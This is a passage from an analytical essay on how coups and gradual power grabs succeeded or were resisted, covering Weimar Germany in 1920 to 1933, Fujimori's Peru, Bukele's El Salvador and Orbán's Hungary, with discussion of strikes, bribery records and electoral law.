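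In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, the strike turned into an armed uprising. The Red Ruhr Army, a workers' force of at least 50,000, took Dortmund and Essen and controlled the region by 22 March. Many of its members wanted to replace the republic with a state run by workers' councils. Ebert's government sent in the army and the Freikorps, including units that had taken part in the coup. They killed more than 1,000 workers, many of them by summary execution.

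The plotters got off lightly. Prosecutors brought 705 cases against civilians and won one conviction. Seeckt, who had refused to defend the government, became head of the army. In the June election, the parties that had founded the republic lost their majority and never recovered it. The general strike brought down the government that soldiers had installed, but it could not make the army loyal to the republic.

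### Prussia, July 1932: the signal that never came

Twelve years later the republic's enemies held its highest offices. President Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal, governed through chancellors who relied on his emergency powers instead of a majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament. One of these chancellors, the conservative Franz von Papen, wanted to remove the government of Prussia, which had more than half of Germany's territory and population. Social Democrats led that government and commanded the state's 90,000 police.

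Prussia's government was already weak. At the state election in April 1932, the Nazis and the Communists won 219 of the 423 seats between them. They would not govern together, and the other parties could not form a majority without one of them, so the old ministers stayed on as caretakers. Papen lifted a ban on the Nazis' paramilitary force, street violence followed, and he cited it as proof that Prussia could not keep order.

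On 20 July 1932 Papen told the Prussian ministers that he was taking over their government under a decree that Hindenburg had signed six days earlier and left undated. Carl Severing, the interior minister, answered that he would yield only to force. That afternoon a police chief whom Papen had just appointed arrived with two officers, and Severing let them lead him out of his office.

Karl van Berk, then a 21-year-old miner in the Ruhr, spent that day waiting for orders. In *Wir haben unsere letzte, unsere große Stunde verpaßt* (1982), an interview with Hans O. Hemmer, he says union members crowded into their building in Oberhausen. They planned to stop the trams, the power stations and the post, and a railwaymen's leader promised that no trains would run. The local secretary rang the miners' union headquarters, which was in touch with the national union federation in Berlin, to ask if anything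 was going to happen. The men waited until three in the morning. On the walk home, an older official told van Berk that the Nazis now knew the leaders were afraid, and would smash the organisation first and then its members.

Prussia went to court instead, represented by Arnold Brecht. The judges refused an interim order on 25 July. In October they found that Prussia had not breached its duties but accepted that the president could intervene to restore order. By then Papen's appointees had been running the state for three months. They had replaced police chiefs and sidelined dozens of senior officials loyal to the republic.

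Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Communists called for a general strike, but the main unions did not, and few workers followed.

### Would workers have struck?

Germany had about six million registered unemployed in 1932. High unemployment weakens a strike because employers can replace strikers more easily, and strikers who lose their jobs have little hope of finding others. According to Van Berk, mine employers needed official permission to dismiss more than 50 people at once, so they gave notice to 49, took back about half of them, and repeated this every month for a year and a half. The mines were also closed for one or two days a week for lack of demand. Three pits near Oberhausen happened to be closed on 20 July, which left their miners free to crowd into the union building.

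Mark Granovetter's model of crowds shows how a modest rise in fear could stop people from acting together. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. In his example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, so the first person acts alone, the others follow one by one, and everyone ends up acting. If the risk of dismissal makes each of them wait for one more person, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody acts.

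Despite unemployment, some workers in vital services still risked going on strike. In November 1932 Berlin's transport workers stopped almost all the city's trams for several days, even though armed police guarded the few that ran, killed four people and helped make more than 500 arrests. But the strike was defeated within a week and involved only one employer in one city. Van Berk's plan also relied on workers in vital services, since railways and power stations need their staff even when coal mines do not. He was sure a strike would have succeeded in the Ruhr, Cologne and Berlin, but admitted he did not know about regions such as East Prussia.

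His confidence deserves some caution, because he was speaking fifty years later and came from a stronghold of the labour movement. But at a union school soon after the takeover, he met participants from mining districts all over Germany, and every one of them thought the leaders should have called a strike. The senior officials who visited the school disagreed. The unemployment figures help explain why leaders doubted a strike would work, but they can't show that workers would have ignored a call, because the unions never made one.

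### A divided labour movement

In *Strategie des Nichtstuns*, Klaus Schönhoven shows how far the two workers' parties had moved apart. From 1929 the Communists, on instructions from Moscow, treated Social Democrats as "social fascists" and their main enemy. In 1931 both they and the Nazis supported a referendum to remove the Prussian government. Social Democrats replied by equating Communists with Nazis.

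The parties also recruited different people. A typical Social Democrat was a skilled worker in his forties, backed by a trade union. Communist recruits were mostly unemployed men in their twenties, and many left within months. Communist membership rose from 133,000 in January 1930 to 330,000 in November 1932, while the Social Democrats had about a million members. So the workers most willing to fight were often unemployed and could not strike, while those who could have stopped the railways belonged to a movement that distrusted confrontation.

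This explanation has good support. In the November 1932 election the two parties together won 37 per cent of the vote and 221 seats, against 33 per cent and 196 seats for the Nazis, so their division wasted a real advantage. The Weimar Republic's *July 1932* attributes the lack of open resistance to Papen to that division and to the army's readiness to crush a revolt.

Yet the left had been bitterly divided in 1920 too. Freikorps under a Social Democratic minister had killed revolutionary workers the year before. The parties still joined the same strike within a day or so, because soldiers in the streets threatened all of them. By 1932 the Communists were a mass party with a rival plan for the state, and many of them expected a Nazi government to fail quickly and give them a chance to take power.

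### A lawful order from the president

Brecht, who saw both crises from inside the government, thought the president's position explained much of the difference. In 1920 the plotters had attacked the constitutional president, so officials could refuse Kapp without breaking their oaths. But the president himself appointed Papen and Hitler chancellor. Most ministry officials supported the president in both cases, Brecht observed, and so the habit of obedience that had defeated Kapp protected Hitler.

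The legal form of Papen's action also affected the Social Democrats. Schönhoven explains that the party ruled out force until its opponents openly broke the constitution. In 1930 the constitutional lawyer Hermann Heller promised that republicans would defend it with weapons if necessary. But Papen arrived with a signed decree under Article 48, which let the president take emergency measures and use the army to restore order. Ebert, a Social Democrat, had used the same article to remove the government of Saxony in 1923. Having accepted the power then, the party could hardly call every use of it a coup, and it had a court case to pursue before it could be certain that Papen had broken the constitution.

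Van Berk thought the leaders failed to recognise what kind of opponents they had and believed until the end that the other side was only talking. Schönhoven warns against judging them by what happened later. The Nazis lost votes in November 1932, their party was in crisis in December, and Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary that its prospects had vanished. In January 1933 even the sharp-eyed journalist Carl von Ossietzky no longer expected a Nazi takeover. Only weeks before Hitler took office, Social Democrats who had chosen to wait had some reason to think that waiting was working.

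### The fear of civil war

On 16 July 1932, four days before Papen acted, the Social Democratic leadership decided not to use force against a takeover. It expected an armed clash between the Prussian police and the army to start a civil war. Union leaders told van Berk's course that a general strike would have meant a bloodbath.

They had reason to be afraid. The army had 100,000 professional soldiers and was under the president's orders this time, and nobody could be sure that the police would fight it. The Ruhr in 1920 had shown that a strike could turn into a battle, and what the army did to workers who lost. Schönhoven adds the example of Austria, where a more united labour movement took up arms in 1934 and failed to save the republic.

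The Austrian defeat is better evidence against an armed rising than against a strike. Van Berk argued that the other side would have had to shoot first. Otto Klepper, a Prussian minister who was in the room with Papen on 20 July, thought Papen looked very uncertain. He reported that the order to the army went out only after Severing made clear that he would not resist. If Klepper was right, a firm refusal might have gained time or better terms. It might also have led to the massacre that the leaders expected, and we cannot tell which from the evidence of 1932.

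None of the four explanations is enough alone. Unemployment made a strike harder to win, the split made it harder to organise, and the president's signature made it harder to justify. Fear of civil war made a mistake about any of these seem more dangerous. The legal difference from 1920 is the best supported explanation, because it accounts for the behaviour of officials as well as unions, and leaders and officials acted as Brecht's explanation would predict. The case for unemployment is weaker than the size of the figure suggests, since the workers with the most leverage still had jobs.

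### Fifty-two days

After Hitler's appointment, the republic's remaining legal protections disappeared quickly and publicly. He had made a new election a condition of taking office. On 27 February, six days before the vote, a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building. Police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, and the Nazis claimed the fire was part of a communist plot.

The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. It suspended personal liberty, the freedoms of expression, press, assembly and association, the privacy of post and telephone calls, and protection against searches and confiscation. Police could now hold opponents without charge, and they arrested thousands of Communists. In Prussia the Nazis made these arrests with a police force that Papen had already taken from the Social Democrats.

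Germans voted on 5 March with a turnout of almost 89 per cent. Despite the arrests, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote and 288 of 647 seats, and needed their conservative partners' 52 seats for a majority. The Social Democrats kept 120 seats and the Communists won 81.

On 23 March Hitler asked the Reichstag for the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament or the president. Because the act overrode the constitution, it needed a two-thirds majority. Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the opera house where members were meeting. None of the Communists could attend, and some Social Democrats were in custody or in hiding. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with 109 members absent. Only Social Democrats voted against it. The upper house approved it the same day with no votes against, and Hindenburg signed it.

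The arrests did not decide the vote. If all 109 absent members had attended and voted against the act, it would have needed 432 votes to pass, and it received 444. The governing parties had only 340 seats, so at least 104 votes came from other parties, mainly the Catholic Centre Party. Those members voted under threat and with promises from Hitler, but together they could have blocked the act. In Seoul, by contrast, 190 legislators voted against a president while his soldiers were inside the building.

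The process took 52 days from Hitler's appointment. Newspapers reported each step and the government published the decrees, so opponents could follow what was happening. But each measure came with a lawful signature or a vote, which made it harder to agree on when to resist. The arrests after 28 February also removed many of the people who might have organised resistance. By then, van Berk recalled, many union members had become indifferent. He collected their dues, with growing difficulty, until May 1933, when the Nazis occupied the union offices.

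### What workers need in order to stop a takeover

Workers have leverage only if the usurper cannot get their work done another way. During the 1920 strike, the artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary (*Käthe Kollwitz über den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch (1920)*) that the western districts of Berlin had electric light on the third day because students and schoolboys were working as emergency volunteers, while her own district was completely dark. Kapp had too few such volunteers to run a country, but automation could one day remove that shortage. In 1932 signalmen and power station engineers still had leverage, though miners at idle pits had almost none.

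Organisation matters because a worker who strikes alone loses his job and achieves nothing. The unions of 1920 could tell millions of people on the same weekend that the others were stopping too. The network still existed in July 1932, and couriers carried the news around the Ruhr within hours. But because the movement was organised to act together, everyone waited for a decision from Berlin, and the men in Oberhausen went home when their leaders said nothing.

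Opponents also needed to agree that the time to strike had come. Ehrhardt's brigade made that clear in 1920 by marching through the Brandenburg Gate. It was less clear after Papen's decree, and each later step towards dictatorship could seem like the wrong time to risk everything. Opponents can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which acts they will strike over, and who may call the strike if their leaders are under arrest or afraid to do so.

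## Peru, 1992 to 2000: a popular self-coup and a government undone by a video

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he had suspended the constitution and closed Congress. Most Peruvians did not want to resist because they agreed with him, unlike the many German workers who had wanted to resist in 1932 and waited for an order. Fujimori stayed in power until November 2000, when his government collapsed within weeks of the release of a video showing his intelligence chief bribing a congressman.

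### Why most Peruvians approved

Fujimori had never held political office when he won the presidency in 1990. His party had a minority in both chambers of Congress. In late 1991 Congress passed a bill to repeal or change some of his security decrees. After the broadcast, soldiers and police put leading opponents under house arrest and occupied major news organisations. Within a month Fujimori had dismissed 13 of the 28 Supreme Court judges and more than a hundred lower-court judges.

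Members of the closed Congress swore in the first vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the rightful president. Their defiance had no effect, whereas in Seoul troops began to leave within minutes of parliament's vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* reported little public support for San Román and quoted a diplomat who attributed this to Fujimori's long campaign to discredit Congress.

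Polls in the first three weeks after the coup put support for it at 70 to 83 per cent, according to Palmer's *Perú 1992*. Palmer describes a public worn out by inflation and war. Prices had risen about two million per cent in five years under the previous president, Alan García. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was bombing Lima and killing local officials. The courts had tried only 5 per cent of the people arrested for terrorist acts, and in early 1992 they released more than 200 convicted guerrillas before their sentences ended. Fujimori had founded his party only months before the 1990 election, so party loyalty, which can lead voters to forgive abuses by their own side, explains little of this support.

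However, people had supported the coup as a temporary measure. The Christian Science Monitor reported a poll in late April in which 90 per cent wanted a return to constitutional rule. In *Popularidad del autogolpe* (2012), the pollster Alfredo Torres explains that people approved because they expected elections to follow at once. Support for the coup fell from 71.7 per cent in April to 40.9 per cent in June, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994). Fujimori's own approval rating stayed much higher. It was above 60 per cent a year after the coup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993), and rarely fell below 50 per cent before mid-1997, according to Mauceri's *Return of the caudillo*.

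The public knew what Fujimori had done but not how long it would last. He had promised not to use the coup to arrange his own re-election, and he broke that promise. Many people also came to credit the coup with successes that had other causes. Torres points out that Fujimori beat hyperinflation with the support of the Congress he later closed, and that undercover police work led to the capture of the Shining Path's leader in 1992. In 2012, 47 per cent of Peruvians still thought the coup had been necessary.

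Public approval helped the coup succeed, but so did the armed forces and police, who backed Fujimori from the first evening. When another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, they opposed him, and he lost office the same day. Fujimori's coup might have succeeded against a more hostile public, but approval made it easier to carry out. According to Conaghan (1996), in *Public Life in the Time of Alberto Fujimori*, he lifted press censorship almost as soon as it was clear that there would be no mass resistance, then cited the free press as evidence that he was a democrat.

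### Foreign pressure and the return of elections

Fujimori faced more opposition abroad. President George H. W. Bush telephoned to say that Peru had to return to democracy, and the United States suspended new aid. The Organization of American States (OAS) condemned the coup and threatened sanctions. Palmer thinks Fujimori had foreseen this and judged that he could withstand it. Peru's currency reserves were high, and Washington had already spent most of that year's aid.

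The pressure changed Fujimori's plans. He had wanted to hold a plebiscite to confirm his support and then stay on as president until 1995. In May he told the OAS that he would let voters elect an assembly to write a new constitution. His supporters won 44 of its 80 seats in November, after one of the main opposition parties boycotted the vote. The new constitution removed the ban on re-election, and in 1995 Fujimori won a second term with 64 per cent of the vote. In *The Permanent Coup* (2005), Conaghan argues that foreign governments had left Fujimori to rebuild democracy even though he despised it.

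Peru now had elections and a free press again, but officials would not act on what the press found. Before the coup, one congressional commission had been investigating an army death squad that had killed fifteen people at a barbecue in Lima, and another had been examining claims by Fujimori's wife that his relatives had profited from donated clothing. Both inquiries ended when Fujimori closed Congress, and his party controlled every committee of the new assembly. By late 1994 an estimated 85 per cent of judges and prosecutors in the provinces held only provisional posts. Conaghan found that newspapers continued to expose abuses, but the authorities either ignored the reports or resolved the cases in the government's favour. In June 1995 the assembly gave an amnesty to soldiers and police accused or convicted of human rights violations since 1980.

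### El Salvador's popular president

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has also used public approval to escape limits on his power. In March 2022 he introduced a state of exception, which gave him emergency powers that he has used against street gangs and that human rights organisations criticise. He began a second consecutive term in 2024, although the constitution prohibited it at the time. In July 2025 the assembly, which his party controls, voted to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen the presidential term to six years, with 57 of 60 members in favour. The electoral tribunal registered him on 20 November 2026 for an election due on 28 February 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). Bukele did not need to close the legislature as Fujimori did, because his party already had the votes, so this is closer to backsliding than to a self-coup.

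Salvadorans can see all of this, and most of them approve of Bukele. His approval was 88.1 per cent in November 2026, according to NTN24's *El 60,4 % de los salvadoreños ve a Bukele como el mejor* (2026). In a September poll reported in Canal 12's *Costo de la vida continúa preocupando a los salvadoreños*, 87 per cent wanted the state of exception to continue and 98 per cent rated his record on security favourably. When pollsters asked in May about his main failures, only 4.3 per cent mentioned arbitrary arrests (El Financiero, *Bukele mantiene la aprobación de los salvadoreños*, 2026).

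These figures may overstate Bukele's support, since people living under emergency powers may be careful about what they tell a stranger. A regional ranking in June put his positive rating at 69.1 per cent, well below the national polls, though Diario Libre's *Bukele se inscribe para tercer mandato sostenido por encuestas* (2026) attributes the gap to different methods. Even the lowest figure is a large majority. But the economy has overtaken violence as Salvadorans' main worry, and if a majority later wanted Bukele gone, they could no longer rely on a term limit to remove him.

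### The intelligence chief's receipts

Fujimori's second term depended on a system of bribery hidden from the public. Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer and later a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers, ran the national intelligence service. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and he kept records. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses those records to compare the bribes he paid to undermine each of Peru's democratic checks. The data cover 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

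Most of the money came from the state. By 2000 the intelligence service had a secret budget of about $1.5 million a month, of which Montesinos could spend $1.1 million without accounting for it. The military and the interior ministry passed him another $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash, and he took more from state contracts and illegal businesses.

Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts. Opposition members of Congress who agreed to change sides also signed a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a promise to follow Montesinos's instructions. One television channel's owners signed a contract that gave him control of their news programmes for $500,000 a month, with a penalty of 1 per cent a day if he paid late. He kept the only copy of the contract. He filmed many of the meetings, including some in which he counted out the cash.

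No court would have enforced these agreements, so Montesinos had to keep people loyal in other ways. He usually paid them monthly, which gave them a reason not to betray him. The tapes proved the recipients' guilt, although he could not release the tapes without exposing himself. They also made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him. Because he dealt with more than 1,600 people, he also needed the tapes as a record of who had promised what.

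McMillan and Zoido estimate the following prices in US dollars. The total for judges is partly a guess, because many payments to them are missing from the records.

| Whom he bribed | Usual monthly payment | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 each | About $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 each | Under $300,000 | Ten from the opposition for a majority |
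| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million each | Over $3 million | All the widely watched ones |

### Does a higher price mean a stronger check?

McMillan and Zoido conclude from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government. A typical channel owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician, and they reason that Montesinos would not have paid so much unless he was removing a serious threat.

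The ratio depends on which payments are compared. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received 100 times as much as a congressman on $15,000 a month, but Channel 2 received only 25 times as much as one on $20,000. It may be fairer to compare whole institutions, since a channel is a company and a judge is one person. Even then, television still cost at least ten times as much as a majority in Congress.

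The owners' wealth must explain some of the difference. A congressman's salary was about $4,500 a month, so $15,000 was a large sum to him but would hardly have interested the owner of a television company. McMillan and Zoido accept this as a partial explanation but point out that the channels were deeply in debt and might have cost even more to bribe if they had been solvent. This answers only part of the objection, because a company in debt can still have a large income. A better test would divide each bribe by what the recipient normally earned, but the article gives no such figure for the channels.

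Bargaining power is a bigger problem for the argument. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos could seek the extra votes he needed from any of the 69 opposition members. He bribed 12 to change parties and five to stay in theirs as informers. If one member asked for too much, he could go to another. But he needed every large television channel, because a single one could broadcast what the others left out.

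An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose power is worth $6 million a month to a briber, and he will lose all of it if either Congress or television turns against him. He needs ten legislators, and plenty are willing to sell their votes for $15,000 each, so Congress costs him $150,000. He also needs three channels. Each owner knows he can bring the briber down alone, so he holds out for $1 million. An owner then gets more than 60 times as much as a legislator, even though losing Congress would hurt the briber just as badly.

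McMillan and Zoido offer this bargaining power as one of two explanations for the prices, so it does not refute their argument, but it limits what we can infer from the prices. They show that television was hard to capture completely, which is valuable in itself because corrupt colleagues can outvote one honest judge but cannot stop one honest channel from broadcasting. They do not show how much damage each institution could have done by turning against the government.

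Montesinos controlled military promotions, so he could reward officers without paying them, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts. Ranking Peru's checks by cash bribes would therefore make the armed forces the weakest, even though Fujimori could hardly have carried out the 1992 coup without them.

McMillan and Zoido's second explanation is that television can make a government's crimes common knowledge among millions of viewers. They argue that Montesinos would benefit from controlling the media alone, and would benefit more if he also controlled the judges. Controlling only the judges would be worthless to him, in their view, because an informed public would remove him anyway.

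The history of Channel 2 makes it harder to separate Montesinos's control of the media from his control of the courts, because he might never have gained the first without corrupt judges. In 1997 the channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then revoked the citizenship of its Israeli-born majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, and the law did not allow foreigners to own a channel. A friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders who supported the government. Ivcher later said he had refused a bribe of $19 million.

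His prices also reflect his own opinion of who was dangerous, and he made a mistake. He took no interest in *El Comercio*, a serious newspaper, because it printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached two million people. He also left alone the newspaper's cable station, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of subscribers. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he may have thought the station harmless, or that its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe.

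### Nine weeks in 2000

On 14 September 2000 the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played a video to journalists in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos giving Alberto Kouri, another opposition congressman, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken the tape from his office, and it reached Olivera and his colleague Luis Iberico. Iberico had been a television journalist until his channel accepted $50,000 to dismiss him and a colleague.

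Montesinos told the channel owners to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him. But Channel N showed the video repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Kouri went on television to say the money was a loan, which probably made more people curious. The other channels then began showing the tape too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had seen or heard about it for the owners to ignore it.

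Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who answered that he could "set the prairie on fire" with his other tapes. Montesinos later fled abroad and left many of the tapes behind. Fujimori left on what looked like a diplomatic trip. He was in a Tokyo hotel on 19 November when his prime minister, Federico Salas, announced that the president was resigning. Salas later confessed that Montesinos had been paying him $30,000 a month.

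The government was in trouble before anyone saw the video. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998. Fujimori had needed Congress to get round the constitution's term limit so he could run again, and many people believed he had rigged the election in May. *The Permanent Coup* describes him sheltering behind police shields on the last night of the campaign while protesters threw eggs and fruit. There was tear gas and fire in central Lima when he began his third term. The plan for another re-election had also divided his supporters. Carlos Ferrero, a congressman who had said in 1995 that Fujimori's victory allowed him to do whatever he liked, left the party and became one of Fujimori's sharpest critics.

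It is therefore impossible to say how much the video achieved by itself. In the same year, a Ukrainian opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited out the demonstrations and stayed in power. His government controlled the newspapers and television, so Ukrainians had to read the transcripts online. This may explain part of the difference in outcome, though the countries also differed in many other ways.

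### What exposure needed

The public saw the evidence only because Montesinos had created it. He filmed his partners because he depended on hundreds of people he could not trust. A plotter who needed fewer partners would have less reason to keep such records. For years, Montesinos had answered newspaper accusations of government corruption with denials and accusations of his own, but he could not do that with a film of himself handing over cash. Even Kouri admitted taking the money, whereas a politician today might say that an AI system had made the video.

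Someone also had to take the tape out of the building. Pinchi Pinchi could do so because Montesinos trusted her with his accounts, and a whistleblower at an AI company would need similar access. She then needed people willing to use the tape. Olivera and Iberico had seats in a Congress that Fujimori had restored only under foreign pressure, and Channel N belonged to a newspaper that had been in business since 1839 and did not need government money. Foreign pressure in 1992 had failed to restore democracy, but it had helped preserve places where opponents could work.

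The video's audience also mattered. In 1992 most Peruvians approved when the president closed Congress, and for years afterwards they read about scandals that had no consequences. By September 2000 many had already protested in the streets against a stolen election, so the video reached people who were angry and still believed they could force the president out.

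## Hungary since 2010: checks weakened by law and in full view

Hungarians re-elected Viktor Orbán's government three times while it took control of the top courts, the public broadcaster and much of the press, and then voted it out by a wide margin in April 2026. In Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos had to bribe judges and television owners in secret, whereas Orbán's government made most of its changes by passing laws that anyone could read. Opposition parties, judges and European institutions objected to the changes at the time.

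Orbán had been prime minister from 1998 to 2002. His party, Fidesz, returned to power in 2010 with its small Christian Democratic ally, KDNP. The Socialists had lost the public's trust in 2006, after a leaked recording revealed their prime minister admitting that they had lied to win an election, and the 2008 financial crisis damaged them further. Fidesz won 53 per cent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, just over the two-thirds needed to change the constitution.

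### A constitution built to outlast elections

Fidesz had not campaigned for a new constitution, but parliament adopted one in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, five weeks after receiving the bill. The Socialists and a green party boycotted the vote, and there was no referendum. When the constitution took effect in January 2012, tens of thousands of people protested outside the Budapest opera house, where the government was celebrating. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, criticised the haste. It also objected that future governments would need two-thirds of parliament to change the rules on many ordinary subjects. The government had the votes it needed and went ahead despite the boycott, protests and criticism.

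Fidesz then put its supporters in charge of public prosecutions, state auditing and media regulation, and chose a loyal president. According to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), many of these appointees had terms of nine or twelve years, so they would stay in office even if Fidesz lost the next election.

The Constitutional Court could have blocked some of these changes. Until 2010 each party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated the court's judges, so government and opposition had to agree. Fidesz changed the committee so that the party could nominate judges without the opposition. When the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay in 2010, parliament took away its power to review most laws on taxes and the budget. Parliament also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of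 the judges.

The court still blocked some measures. In January 2013 it struck down a law requiring voters to register before an election, and Fidesz dropped the idea. But two months later parliament amended the constitution to include several other measures the court had rejected, so the court could no longer strike them down.

In 2011 the government also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed hundreds of senior judges at once. The European Commission, which enforces European Union law, took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice and won in November 2012. The Commission had to argue age discrimination at work, because EU law clearly prohibited that but had no clear rule against reshaping a judiciary. Hungary reversed the change in 2013, but Global Rift points out that the government had already reshaped the courts by then.

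András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had publicly criticised the lower retirement age. Parliament used a reorganisation of his court to end his term three and a half years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression, but the ruling did not give him his job back.

### How 45 per cent of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

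A new electoral law, also passed in 2011, cut parliament to 199 seats. Voters choose 106 members in single-member districts, and party lists fill the other 93. The law abolished the second round of voting in the districts, which had given opposition voters a chance to unite behind one candidate.

It also gave winners an unusual bonus. Many countries with mixed systems compensate losing parties, and Hungary does this by adding the votes of defeated district candidates to their parties' list totals. But Hungary also adds the votes that a winning candidate did not need. If a candidate wins by 30,000 votes to 20,000, she needed only 20,001, so the other 9,999 are added to her party's list total.

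| Election | Largest party | List vote | Districts won | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old law) | Fidesz–KDNP | 52.7% | 173 of 176 | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 44.9% | 96 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49.3% | 91 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54.1% | 87 of 106 | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 96 of 106 | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

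Fidesz's share of the vote fell by almost eight percentage points between 2010 and 2014, but the party kept its two-thirds majority. Opposition voters were split among a left-wing alliance, the far-right party Jobbik and a green party, so Fidesz could win a district with well under half the vote. If the parties that entered parliament in 2014 had shared the seats in proportion to their list votes, Fidesz would have had about 93, too few for even a simple majority.

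Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority in both 2014 and 2018, so any small advantage could have been decisive. One came from ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who had gained the right to vote by post and overwhelmingly supported Fidesz. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said in 2014 that the governing party had an undue advantage, but their criticism did not change the law. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority through two by-elections in 2015, and a constitutional amendment on migration failed by two votes in November 2016. This check on its power lasted until Fidesz regained the two-thirds majority in 2018.

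The electoral law explains Fidesz's two-thirds majority in parliament, but not why the party came first. In 2022 it won 54 per cent of the vote against an alliance of six opposition parties, and would have governed under almost any electoral system.

### Advertising contracts and emergency decrees

In 2010 parliament created a media council and gave all five seats to Fidesz nominees for nine years. Thousands of people protested. The European Commission obtained a few amendments to the media law, but the council stayed as it was.

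The government then used public money to weaken critical outlets. Ministries and state companies, which are large advertisers, moved their spending to friendly media. Critical outlets lost income, which made them easier for businessmen close to Fidesz to buy. In 2018 people around Orbán put hundreds of outlets into one foundation, KESMA, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* cites an estimate by two media research groups that Fidesz had direct or indirect influence over about 80 per cent of the media market before the 2026 election. Unlike Montesinos, Orbán's government could reward media owners openly, through ordinary advertising budgets.

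When the pandemic began in March 2020, parliament passed a law that let the government rule by decree. The opposition had offered to support the law if it included a time limit, but Fidesz passed it without one. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes successive states of emergency since then, which the government used to impose sweeping measures unrelated to the emergencies. By April 2026 two were in force, one over the war in Ukraine and one over mass migration, although Hungary was not at war and few migrants were arriving.

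A Sovereignty Protection Office, created in 2023, investigated journalists and civil society groups that received foreign money. Its targets included the Hungarian branch of Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó. In 2025 parliament passed laws that allowed police to ban Pride marches. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest anyway, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged the city's mayor, who had helped organise the event.

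### What the European Union achieved

The EU had two ways to put pressure on Orbán. One was Article 7 of its treaty, which allows member states to suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously and persistently violates the Union's values. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. But all the other member states must agree to a suspension, and Poland, whose government faced the same procedure, promised to veto it. The procedure never reached the sanctions stage against either country, as LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) notes.

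Party politics also protected Orbán. Until 2021, Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament. In tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*, the Hungarian Social Democrat Klára Dobrev accuses that group of looking away for more than ten years.

Withholding money achieved more, though the gain did not last. In December 2022 the member states suspended €6.3 billion because of corruption risks, and the Commission held back other funds. Hungary passed a law in 2023 that strengthened a council of judges, and the Commission then released about €10 billion. HuffPost Greece's *Κρίση Κράτους Δικαίου στην Ουγγαρία* describes a resolution that the European Parliament passed in November 2025 by 415 votes to 193. In it, Parliament listed the weakening of that council among its concerns and condemned the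 release of the money. The Commission had found no progress on seven of its eight rule-of-law recommendations from 2024.

### Why knowledge was not enough

By 2022 the European Parliament was calling Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". Opponents easily saw what Orbán was doing, and people who followed politics closely understood it. But each measure was a separate law with its own justification, and it is much harder to organise a national strike against a lower retirement age for judges than against soldiers marching into the capital. Those who objected usually had a right to be heard but no power to block anything. The European courts had some power, but they took a year or more to rule.

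Voters had the most leverage, but many liked other things Fidesz offered, such as tax breaks for families, capped energy bills and opposition to immigration. An experiment helps show how much voters will give up to defend democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 American voters to make 16 choices each between two candidates for a state legislature. They randomly assigned each candidate's age, sex, race, occupation, experience, party and policies. In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

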